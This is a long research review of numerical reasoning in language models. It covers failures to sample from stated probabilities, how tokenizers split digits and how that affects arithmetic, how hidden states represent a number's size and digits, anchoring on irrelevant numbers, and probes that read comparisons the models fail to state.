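GPT-4-turbo favoured the right colour but too strongly, treating a two-to-one majority as near certainty. GPT-4o-mini favoured the wrong colour, and Lovering and colleagues found out why by varying the counts. With purple first and white second, it favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers they tried, including the half in which white was more common, so it neglected the counts when choosing between the colours. With white first, the same model tended to favour the more numerous colour, so it could use the counts, but whether it did depended on which colour came first. Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second option instead.

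Overreaction and neglect can look identical in a single answer, but changing the counts can distinguish them. A model that always picks the larger group changes its answer when the other colour takes the lead, but not when the lead grows from one marble to fifty. A model that always picks the first colour never changes its answer. Oddly, GPT-4o was far more confident about a lead of one marble than about a lead of 47, although the colours differed between the two examples and colour alone can affect the answer.

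Across 165,000 problems of this kind, always assigning 70% to the larger group came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the twelve models did. Randomly chosen probabilities also did slightly better on average than the best model, GPT-3.5.

### Do newer models do better?

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but later ones make similar errors. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. The models almost never answered "1" when the requested probability was below 50%, and almost always did when it was above 50%. In a more realistic problem, a DNA fragment matched two genes equally well, and earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. Five models, including GPT-5, worked out that they should choose A 40% of the time, but then almost never chose it.

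Google's 2026 models can't reliably make choices in the proportions they are given. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to guard one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and another server only about once in a thousand. An attacker who knew this could target the rarely guarded server and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choices were even. Gemini 3.5 Flash was just as exploitable.

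A model can read a probability correctly and still not follow it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls, and when they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to make the problem worse. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the average sampling error grew from 0.24 to 0.44 over three rounds of such training, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the maximum error.

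GPT-4o's 99.7% in the marble test therefore probably reflects a failure to turn a probability it could state into a random choice, rather than a belief that the marble was almost certainly red. If asked for the chance of red, it might well have said about half. People are also bad at choosing randomly. Lovering and colleagues had volunteers and GPT models play a coin-guessing game that rewards unpredictability, and only 7% of the human sequences passed a statistical test for randomness, compared with 19 to 43% of the models'.

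Small models can be much further off. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that a coin had a 0.5% chance of heads, and the model assigned 67.8% to heads. Targeted training reduced this to 4.1%. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also reports that such training carries over to distributions not used in training.

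The gap between stating a probability and acting on it matters for the company filings because the sell probabilities there came from next-word probabilities or repeated choices. If a model's choices behave like a step function, evidence can flip them when the case is close and leave them unchanged otherwise, regardless of the risk the model would state. Results from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite give some reason for concern, because between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens the disclosure's effect on its recommendations fell from 16.5 points to 4.2, while the effect on its stated default risk barely changed, from 5.7 points to 5.3. The concern is weaker for the main model, a base model without the assistant training that sharpens the step, but some of the reported loss of influence may still depend on how the researchers asked the question.

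### Which is larger, and by how much

In both experiments, models often responded to which quantity was larger but not properly to how much larger it was. When the document was long, Qwen3.5-9B-Base gave nearly the same sell probability for a mild risk as for a severe one. GPT-4o made the opposite error and treated 99 marbles against 98 as a very large difference.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that models responded weakly to amounts of money even in short prompts. Models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, and the researchers fitted a curve in which the rating grows with the amount raised to a power. The nine assistant models had powers between 0.01 and 0.37. At 0.37, ten times the money produces 2.3 times the rating, and at 0.01 it produces practically the same rating. A power below 1 isn't necessarily an error,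 because feelings needn't be proportional to money, but a model near 0.01 hardly uses the amount at all.

If a model scales its responses this poorly, it will underweight some figures and overweight others. It might treat a rise of 30 beats per minute in one patient's heart rate much like a rise of 5 in another's, and so underestimate how serious the first is or overestimate the second.

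## How are numbers cut into tokens, and what does that cost?

If models respond weakly to amounts, the tokenizer may be one cause, because it often cuts a number into pieces before the model receives it. The way it cuts numbers has caused large arithmetic errors, which newer models can mostly avoid by writing thousands of reasoning tokens. There is much less reason to think it determines how much weight a model gives a figure in a judgement. In the conflict test by Carletti and colleagues, models whose tokenizers cut numbers the same way preferred opposite sources.

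### Why 710 had a token and 711 didn't

Most tokenizers come from a procedure called byte pair encoding. It starts with a large sample of text and a vocabulary of single characters (strictly, bytes). It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and merges every occurrence of it. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several.

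Early tokenizers treated digits like any other characters. A three-digit string got a token only if its parts occurred together often enough to be merged before the vocabulary was full. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) maps the result for GPT-3. Nearly all multiples of ten had a token, presumably because people write round numbers more often, but otherwise there was little pattern. For example, 710 had its own token but 711 didn't. The tokenizer split four-digit numbers in different places depending on which pieces had tokens, so two numbers that differed by one could reach the model in quite different forms.

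Developers later added fixed rules for splitting numbers. Some made every digit its own token, so 118 always becomes 1, 1, 8. Others gave a token to every string of one, two or three digits (1,110 tokens in all), so 118 stays whole.

Three-digit tokens make the input shorter, but the model has to learn what each one means separately. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, ask how often 153 would have to appear in the training text for a model to learn how it differs from 154. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also points out that a model that writes the answer 578 as one token must work out the whole number in a single pass, whereas a model that writes single digits only has to work out one digit per pass.

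For numbers with more than three digits, the tokenizer also has to group digits from the left or from the right. Grouping from the right, as people do with commas, splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. Grouping from the left splits it into 123, 456 and 7. With left grouping, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it, so 123 stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 but for 12,300 in 12345. With right grouping, 123 can only stand for 123 units, thousands, millions and so on. The model still has to infer which of these applies from the token's position, as Chetverina (2026) notes in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*.

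### A sum that doesn't line up

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used three-digit groups formed from the left. Singh and Strouse illustrate the trouble with 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each token in the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. In other sums, a 1 might also carry into the next group to the left, but the columns would still line up.

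With left grouping, the first column gives 830 + 352 = 1182. The second gives 208 + 945 = 1153, which leaves 153 and carries a 1, so the first column becomes 1183. The last column gives 6. The digits are now correct (1183, 153, 6), but the tokenizer splits the answer into 118, 315, 36. The second token of the answer therefore combines the last digit of the first column with two digits of the second. This happens because the answer has eight digits and the numbers being added have seven, so each group boundary in the answer falls one digit earlier than the matching column boundary.

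### What commas did for GPT-3.5

OpenAI's interface accepted text but not tokens, so Singh and Strouse couldn't choose the grouping directly. They wrote the numbers with commas, and because the tokenizer always made each comma a separate token, the digits of 8,302,080 were split into 8, 302 and 080. They showed models from March 2023 eight solved examples, then tested them on random sums of two numbers with seven to nine digits each. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

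The commas seem to have helped because of how they grouped the digits. To test whether they helped by making numbers look more like those in ordinary prose, the researchers replaced them with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs. GPT-3.5 did about as well with 8#302#080, which hardly anyone writes. Commas also add tokens, and each extra token gives the model another round of computation. But when the researchers put separators into the left-grouped numbers, which added just as many tokens, accuracy didn't recover and often fell. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't help enough either.

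In a larger set of 1,300 sums, GPT-3.5 with left grouping had an accuracy of 8.25% when the answer was longer than both numbers being added, as in the example. In nearly all the failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the first one in the second token, where the columns stop lining up. The number of carries made no clear difference, so the errors weren't just due to harder arithmetic.

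GPT-3.5 could evidently still add accurately when the two numbers' groups didn't line up with each other, though, as long as the answer lined up with one of them. With left grouping, it missed only 56 of the 900 sums where the answer was as long as the longer number. In two thirds of those 900 sums, the two numbers had different lengths, so their groups were misaligned.

GPT-3.5 made these errors in calculating rather than in reading the digits. When the examples showed it how to copy the problem out with commas before solving it, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. It could recover all the digits from the left-grouped tokens, but it regrouped them only when it wrote them out with commas.

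People usually write 8,302,080 with commas in a report, but JSON doesn't allow commas inside a number, and in a CSV file commas normally separate fields. A tokenizer that groups digits from the left can therefore split the same number one way in a sentence and another way in a data file. A single-digit tokenizer produces the same digits in both.

### Training the same model with different tokens

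Singh and Strouse wrote that the ideal experiment would train the same model design on the same data with different number tokens. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, did this with small models of 117 million parameters, as baselines for their own encoding, BitTokens. The model with single-digit tokens got 78% of multiplications exactly right, and the model with tokens of up to three digits got 29%. For division the figures were 51% and 38%, and for addition 96% and 93%. Both models found the largest or smallest number in a list 99% of the time.

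The single-digit model was probably trained on fewer problems, because the total number of training tokens was fixed and each number took up more of them. That makes its lead more impressive. But the lead also depended on the order of the training problems, which normally went from easy to hard. Without that ordering, the single-digit model's multiplication score (the average share of leading digits it got right) fell from 89% to 48%, while the other model's fell from 45% to 34%.

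The best direction for three-digit groups is harder to establish. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizer configurations and scored each tokenizer on how closely it followed grouping from the right. Models whose tokenizers scored higher predicted computer code better but did worse on a test of English grammar. Digit grouping can hardly have caused the grammar result, which Meister traces to five tokenizers built with a different algorithm. Those five happened to use single digits and to do well on grammar. The score therefore partly measured which algorithm had built the tokenizer, and the result for code might have a similar explanation.

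### Long calculations in newer models

Kreitner and colleagues also tested eight large models from 2025 on 500 problems per task, with up to 15 significant digits, and told them not to use calculators or code. The results for GPT-5 show how much it depended on reasoning tokens:

| Task | Exactly right, minimal reasoning | Exactly right, high reasoning | Average tokens, high reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
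| Largest or smallest in a list | 98.8% | 100% | 585 |
| Sorting | 98.4% | 99.8% | 669 |
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 19,709 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 used only 20 to 40 tokens per answer. The other models showed broadly the same pattern. All of them were at least 95% accurate at sorting and at finding the largest or smallest number, even without reasoning. This suggests that the mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9, which Chetverina attributes largely to tokenization, had become rare by 2025. Two models had more trouble placing a number in the right interval, a task that resembles checking a reading against an alarm limit. Without reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick got 76% of these questions right and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 81%.

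Kreitner and colleagues' description of addition as almost solved depends on the measure used. They mainly scored each calculation by the share of significant digits that were right before the first error, and by that measure every model scored at least 79% on addition. When only exact answers counted, models with little or no reasoning scored between 50% and 82%, and models with extensive reasoning scored between 84% and 98%.

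They put the length of a difficult calculation at 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used far fewer, averaging about 1,800 tokens for a multiplication and 3,100 for a division, and it still got 87% of the multiplications exactly right. So the number of tokens seems to depend partly on how a model has learned to reason, and not only on how difficult the calculation is. All these models have since been superseded, and their successors may use fewer tokens.

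A judgement often doesn't need an exact answer. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 14.2% of products exactly right, but its average score for leading digits was 30.9%. These figures imply that its wrong products were typically right to about three digits. The same calculation gives about two digits for standard deviations. An error in the fourth digit would matter in an audit, but it would hardly change a judgement about whether a patient is getting worse.

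### Which scheme do current models use?

Developers haven't settled on one way to split numbers into tokens. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes splitting them into single digits, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) finds that Qwen3.8 still does this, while MiniMax-M3.1-Flash uses groups of up to three digits. Google's Gemini 2.5 models use single digits, according to Kreitner and colleagues. Meta used single digits in Llama 1 and 2 but has used groups of up to three since Llama 3. OpenAI's open-weight models still use groups of up to three, as Dutulescu and colleagues report, and Meister describes GPT-4o as grouping digits from the left, like GPT-4.

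Single-digit tokens did not give the Gemini models a decisive advantage in multiplication in the frontier tests. With little or no reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 21% of products exactly right and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14%, compared with 23% for Kimi K2 and 14% for GPT-5. With extensive reasoning, GPT-5 reached 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 42%. The way numbers were split into tokens made a large difference between small models that were otherwise alike, but other differences evidently matter more between large models from different companies.

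### Does the tokenizer decide which source a model follows?

The readings in the conflict test by Carletti and colleagues all had two decimals, such as 0.38. A single-digit tokenizer splits this into 0, a point, 3 and 8, while Llama 3's keeps 38 together. No run of digits in a reading is longer than two, so grouping digits from the left or from the right gives the same tokens. The question also didn't require a long sum. The misalignment that caused errors in GPT-3.5's additions therefore can't be why Llama followed the written summary.

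Splitting numbers into single digits might still weaken them in some other way, such as by spreading one value over several tokens. If that were the main cause, models with single-digit tokenizers should favour text. Checking this requires the tokenizers of the exact model versions tested. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) lists the tokens that three of these versions produce. Gemma-2-9B-It and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 use one token per digit, although Mistral's tokenizer also puts a space token in front of the number. *Benford's Curse* (2025) also classifies Gemma 2 and Mistral as using single-digit tokens. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has single tokens for numbers such as 10, 99 and 100.

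There is strong but indirect evidence that Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits. Qwen's first technical report, Cacioli's list for Qwen2.5 and the description of Qwen3.8 all show single-digit tokens, and Qwen3 came out between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.8. Dutulescu and colleagues also describe Qwen models as using single digits. Kreitner and colleagues list Qwen3 among the models with multi-digit tokens, which appears to be a mistake.

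| Model | Digits per token | Preference in plain conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 (1.7B to 14B) | one | readings |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | one | balanced |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | one | summary |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | up to three | summary |

The three model families that split numbers into single digits span the full range of preferences between text and figures, and Llama, which splits numbers differently, had the same preference as Mistral. Splitting numbers into digits is therefore not enough to make a model favour text, and keeping them whole is not enough to make it favour figures.

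Tokenization also doesn't explain why some models handled the readings less consistently than others. When Carletti and colleagues showed only the readings and relabelled the risk as a patient's, a machine's or a financial asset's, Mistral's accuracy changed by 18 percentage points on average and Llama's by 9. Gemma's accuracy didn't change, although its tokenizer splits digits the same way as Mistral's.

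This inference comes from four model families that also differ in training data, design and age. It rules out the tokenizer as the sole explanation, but those other differences could hide a smaller effect. Qwen3 might favour the readings even more strongly if its tokenizer kept 38 whole. Researchers could look for such an effect within one model using Singh and Strouse's method, for example by putting separators between the digits in Llama's readings and repeating the conflict test. They would also need to put separators into some irrelevant text, since unusual formatting alone could change the answer.

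Tokenization could also affect how much weight a model gives numbers by changing how many tokens they take up. Kreitner and colleagues' sorting problems averaged 34 input tokens with groups of up to three digits and 60 with single digits, so a long table could take up far more of the context with single-digit tokenization. In Liu and Liu's long filings, unrelated prose weakened the effect of the risk disclosures, but nobody has shown that extra digit tokens do the same.

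## Does the model represent how large a number is?

Language models mostly do represent how large a number is. Researchers can read a number's rough size, and often its exact value, from a model's hidden states. But the hidden states also reflect how the number is written, and other numbers in the context can disturb them. This matters for weighting because a model can hardly respond to the difference between 94 and 118 if both produce nearly the same hidden state.

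Researchers often study what a hidden state contains by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of a number, such as its last digit, from the hidden state. They then test the probe on numbers that weren't in its training data. If it succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, though the model may not use it. Such studies have produced three accounts of how models represent numbers, which seem at first to contradict each other.

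### A circle for each digit

If a model stored a number as a single quantity, its errors in addition should mostly be small. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found instead that a model adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. It also compared close numbers about as accurately as distant ones, picking the larger of two numbers 94% of the time when they differed only in the units and 92% of the time when they differed only in the hundreds.

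Levy and Geva propose that the model represents each digit separately, as one of ten evenly spaced positions on a circle, like a clock with ten hours, where 9 is next to 0. The number 375 would then be three clocks showing 3, 7 and 5. Probes based on this idea recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that put the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time.

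Llama's tokenizer keeps 375 as one token and Mistral's splits it into digits, but both models represent digits as positions on a circle. Llama must therefore have learned from its training text which digits each token stands for.

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it sums such as 375 + 0 and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The answer changed exactly as intended in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Swapping in a random number would produce the intended answer only 0.1% of the time, so the circles do affect the answer. The model may also represent the number in other ways.

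### A logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. The increase in the patient's heart rate from 88 to 118 beats per minute covers about the same distance as going from 3 to 4.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models place numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. They took the hidden states for numbers of increasing length, found the line along which these states varied most, and measured the gaps between numbers near 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. On a linear scale, each gap would be ten times the one before, and on a logarithmic scale all the gaps would be equal. The fitted ratio of each gap to the one before was between 0.54 and 1.33, much closer to the logarithmic value of 1 than to the linear value of 10.

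The evidence is uneven. In Llama-3.1-8B, the line barely kept the numbers in order. When the researchers instead chose the line that best predicted the numbers' values, the factor ranged from 1.15 to about 15. Random strings of letters, matched to the numbers in length, also lined up well in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, so part of the apparent scale could reflect how long a number is rather than how large.

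### Patterns that repeat

The third account concerns features that rise and fall regularly as numbers increase. A feature with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a feature with period 10 follows the last digit, so it has the same value for 118 and 128. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and also in word vectors that predate large language models.

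The same periods appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so a repeating pattern in a model is weak evidence that it has learned anything useful about numbers. To show this, Fu and colleagues trained several small networks on the same text and used probes to predict each number's last digit, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The probes scored 85 on a transformer, the design behind most current language models. They did no better than guessing on an LSTM, an older design, even though its period-10 pattern was stronger, because other variation in its vectors hid the pattern.

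The transformer seems to have learned about numbers partly from the words around them. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from another text, the probe's score on the transformer fell from 85 to 29.

Many repeating patterns together can identify a number exactly. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) put numbers into ordinary sentences, including medical ones and recipes, and trained probes that combine waves of different periods. In six models, these probes recovered the exact value more than 90% of the time in most layers, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. The single large circle probably failed because its neighbouring positions are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. With several waves, the slow ones can give the approximate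 value and the fast ones the digits, like the hour and minute hands of a clock.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that numbers can be decoded almost perfectly even from the vectors that models assign to their tokens before the first layer, except in OLMo 2 32B. The paper also traces some arithmetic errors to imprecise number vectors, and correcting those vectors improved accuracy.

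### How the accounts fit together

Under Weber's law, people notice a difference between two quantities when it is large enough relative to the quantities. Someone who can barely tell 10 from 12 can barely tell 100 from 120. A logarithmic scale would produce this behaviour. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested for such a scale in transformers, using methods from research on human perception.

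Cacioli measured the distance between hidden states for every pair among 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the differences between the numbers' logarithms, but only 0.51 to 0.69 with the ordinary differences. Logarithmic size explained 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances, and digit count explained 8 to 15%.

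The three accounts can all be true because a hidden state in these models has about 4,000 components, enough to hold a rough scale in some directions and the digits in others. The numbers 118 and 119 almost coincide on the scale but are 36 degrees apart on the circle for units, while 118 and 718 share two digits but are far apart on the scale. A study that compares numbers across a wide range will mostly detect the scale, and a probe for digits will detect the circles. A logarithmic curve is also nearly straight over a short stretch, which is why earlier researchers could fit straight lines to it.

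Cacioli's percentages don't show that the circles are less important than the scale, though. "Digit count" means how many digits a number has, which doesn't determine what those digits are.

A model can represent numbers on a clear scale and still answer badly. Llama and Mistral had equally logarithmic hidden states in Cacioli's study. But when asked which of two written numbers was larger, with A and B as the options, Llama was right 99.9% of the time and Mistral 50%, because Mistral chose by position. The prompt format probably caused this, since Mistral was nearly always right on the number comparisons in another part of the study. The same weakness may explain why rearranging the answer options affected Mistral so much when Carletti and colleagues gave it only the risk readings. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also reports that models' answers fall short of what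 probes can recover.

### Is 231 or 357 closer to 331?

The number 331 is closer in value to 357 than to 231, with differences of 26 and 100. But it looks more like 231, which differs from it in only one digit. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) used such cases in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* to test whether how numbers are written affects how models compare them.

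They first asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances:

numerical distance = 1 − exp(−|ln *x* − ln *y*|)

spelling distance = the fewest digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn *x* into *y*

For positive numbers, the first formula equals one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It gives 0.07 for 331 and 357 and 0.30 for 331 and 231, so 357 is about four times as close to 331 as 231 is. In spelling, 231 is closer to 331, because it takes one digit replacement instead of two.

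Averaged over the models, a blend of the two distances explained 73% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.726). Numerical distance alone explained 61% and spelling alone 21%. Part of the effect of spelling may come from a reasonable reading of the question, since "similar" could refer to spelling. When the researchers wrote each number as int(331), which marks it as an integer in computer code, spelling alone still explained 16%.

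A second test removed the ambiguity. For example, the model needed a compound at 785 parts per million and had to choose the test tube with the most similar concentration, either 685 or 791. The table shows how often three of the models chose the tube whose number was spelled more like the target, which was always the wrong choice.

| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
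| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The other three models had error rates between those of GPT-4o and the larger Llama. With five-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guessing.

The similarity ratings predicted these errors poorly. Spelling alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in Llama-3.1-70B's, yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube. A model can apparently represent both a number's spelling and its value, and still use the right one when the question makes clear which matters. The six models Marjieh and colleagues tested all date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

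### Similar spelling in document search

Spelling has a stronger influence in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a computer can search for texts with similar meanings. Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 of them on physical measurements in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*. Two of the most popular models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Given one measurement and two others to compare with it, the models ranked the two correctly by nearness 68% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

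Opitz and Michail tested whether models respond to a number's value or its written form by comparing random numbers, half of them whole and half with five decimals. In 19 of the 24 models, the similarity between two numbers' vectors followed the written strings more closely than the values. For pairs of whole numbers, shared characters were the better predictor of similarity in all 24. Larger and newer models weren't clearly better. Reweighting the components of the vectors only raised the share of correct rankings from 67% to 68%, so the problem isn't just in how the vectors are compared.

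Embedding models don't make judgements, so the result is weak evidence of how a language model weighs a number in its context. But some systems use embedding models to choose which documents enter that context. A search for patients with a heart rate near 118 might then rank a record with 178 above one with 121, and the language model would not receive the closer match.

### Interference from other numbers

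In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant numbers in a prompt affect a model's numerical answers. They asked four models for facts such as a city's area or a person's birth year, after showing them similar questions and answers about other places or people. The models' answers shifted towards the average of the example answers, even after the researchers controlled for the correct answer. The effect was stronger with more examples and in smaller models.

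A probe of the hidden states at the question mark, just before the answer, also gave higher values for the requested quantity when the numbers in the examples were higher. This shift affected the answer less in the larger models.

Models also seem to represent different quantities in overlapping ways. In some models, a probe trained to predict when people started work predicted their year of birth better than a probe trained on birth years did. If the representations of vital signs overlap in the same way, one reading could distort another, but Takagi and colleagues only tested facts the models had to recall from training. A model that is unsure of a city's area might also reasonably take the examples as a hint about the likely range.

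*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev gave different average sentences for the same shoplifting case depending on the total of two dice it read first, even though a dice roll has no bearing on the right sentence. Psychologists call this anchoring. Jev answered each of nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts, so it wasn't generally careless. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), longer reasoning didn't reduce anchoring. An instruction to restate every number first reduced it slightly, but the reduction could have been due to chance. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models resist anchors when they are confident in their answer, even if that answer is wrong.

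In anchoring, an irrelevant number influences a judgement. This is the opposite of underweighting, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally discount numbers.

### From 94 to 101 beats per minute

Most of these problems should not obscure large differences in size. Platelet counts of 30 and 300 are far apart on the logarithmic scale, so a small disturbance won't make one look like the other. Smaller differences are easier to obscure. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli examined numbers from 70 to 130, the range that contains all five of the patient's heart rates. The logarithmic scale predicted the distances between hidden states much less well in this range than between 1 and 1,000. The highest correlation in any layer for the narrower range was 0.44 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.14 for Mistral.

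The predictions improved when Cacioli added a jump between 99 and 100, where numbers gain a third digit. Llama's correlation rose to 0.68 and Mistral's to 0.32. The heart rate rises by 7 to 8% both from 94 to 101 and from 101 to 109, but the first step probably changes the hidden state more because it crosses this boundary.

For heart rates, the jump happens to be in a useful place, because doctors usually call a resting rate above 100 fast. But Cacioli found no comparable jump at 150, or where temperatures pass from cold to hot. A fall in blood oxygen from 91% to 89% may also matter a great deal to a doctor, but it doesn't change the number of digits.

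Models may still be able to tell 91 from 89, because the exact digits are in the context and Llama could nearly always say which of two written numbers was larger. It did worse when the quantities were in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". It was right 75% of the time when they differed by 5%, and 89% when one was three times the other. A model therefore has to use the exact digits to detect a small difference or apply a threshold, while it can also detect a large difference from the numbers' rough size. Most of these experiments used whole numbers up to 1,000 or 2,000 and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about decimals, such as the risk readings in the conflict test, or about the strongest models of late 2026.

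A compressed scale might help explain why some models respond so weakly to amounts of money or to the severity of a financial risk, but no experiment has yet connected the scale to these weak responses. It can't explain why GPT-4o treated the difference between 99 and 98 marbles as nearly decisive, because those numbers are very close together on a logarithmic scale.

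## Where is a number lost between reading and answering?

If a model's hidden states contain the right information but its answer is wrong, the error arose after reading. Researchers have found this pattern in small models that compare numbers or count things, and traced some of the errors to the last step, where the model turns a hidden state into a word. But the gap between what a probe can read from the hidden states and what the model answers is easy to exaggerate, because a probe gets training that the model doesn't. In one comparison on time series, probes did nearly as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one.

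### Training a probe

To find out whether a model has worked out which of two numbers is larger, a researcher gives it thousands of questions with known answers and records the hidden state at the last token of each. A linear probe multiplies each component *h* of the hidden state by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Training adjusts the weights and the offset *b* until the score is positive when the first number is larger and negative when the second is larger. To estimate a number's size, the researcher instead fits the score to the number's logarithm.

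A successful probe shows that the model's hidden state contains the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers keep probes simple because a complicated one could extract the two numbers and compare them itself.

A linear probe on the last layer can also help show where a number is lost. Like the probe, the model's output step takes weighted sums of the last hidden state, with one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. *RepProbe* (2026), a test of whether video models can count repeated actions, therefore argues that a linear probe has no more power than the model's own output step. If the probe reads the right count from the last hidden state and the model still gives a wrong one, the count was available and the output step failed to use it. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the probe's weights only have to work for one question, while the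 model's have to work for every possible text.

### Is 5.7 × 10² larger than 580?

The answer is 580, because 5.7 × 10² is 570. Yuchi, Du and Eisner tested seven small models on questions like this in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They trained probes on 8,000 questions and used 1,600 others to test both the probes and the models' own answers. They gave each model one solved example before it answered.

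| Model | Own answer | Probe | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with probe term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
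| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

GPT-4.1, whose hidden states outsiders can't probe, answered 94% correctly when the two numbers were in different notations, where guessing would give 50%. When both numbers were in the same notation, models compared them perfectly. This failure wouldn't affect a patient's heart rates, which all come in one notation, but it could matter in a lab report that gives one bacterial count as 1.2 × 10⁵ and another as 90,000.

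The models seem to compare the two numbers internally, not just store their sizes for a probe to compare. Yuchi and colleagues used a probe to estimate each number's size, then ranked the two estimates. This ranking was less accurate when the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%. A probe trained directly on the comparison generally did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven models.

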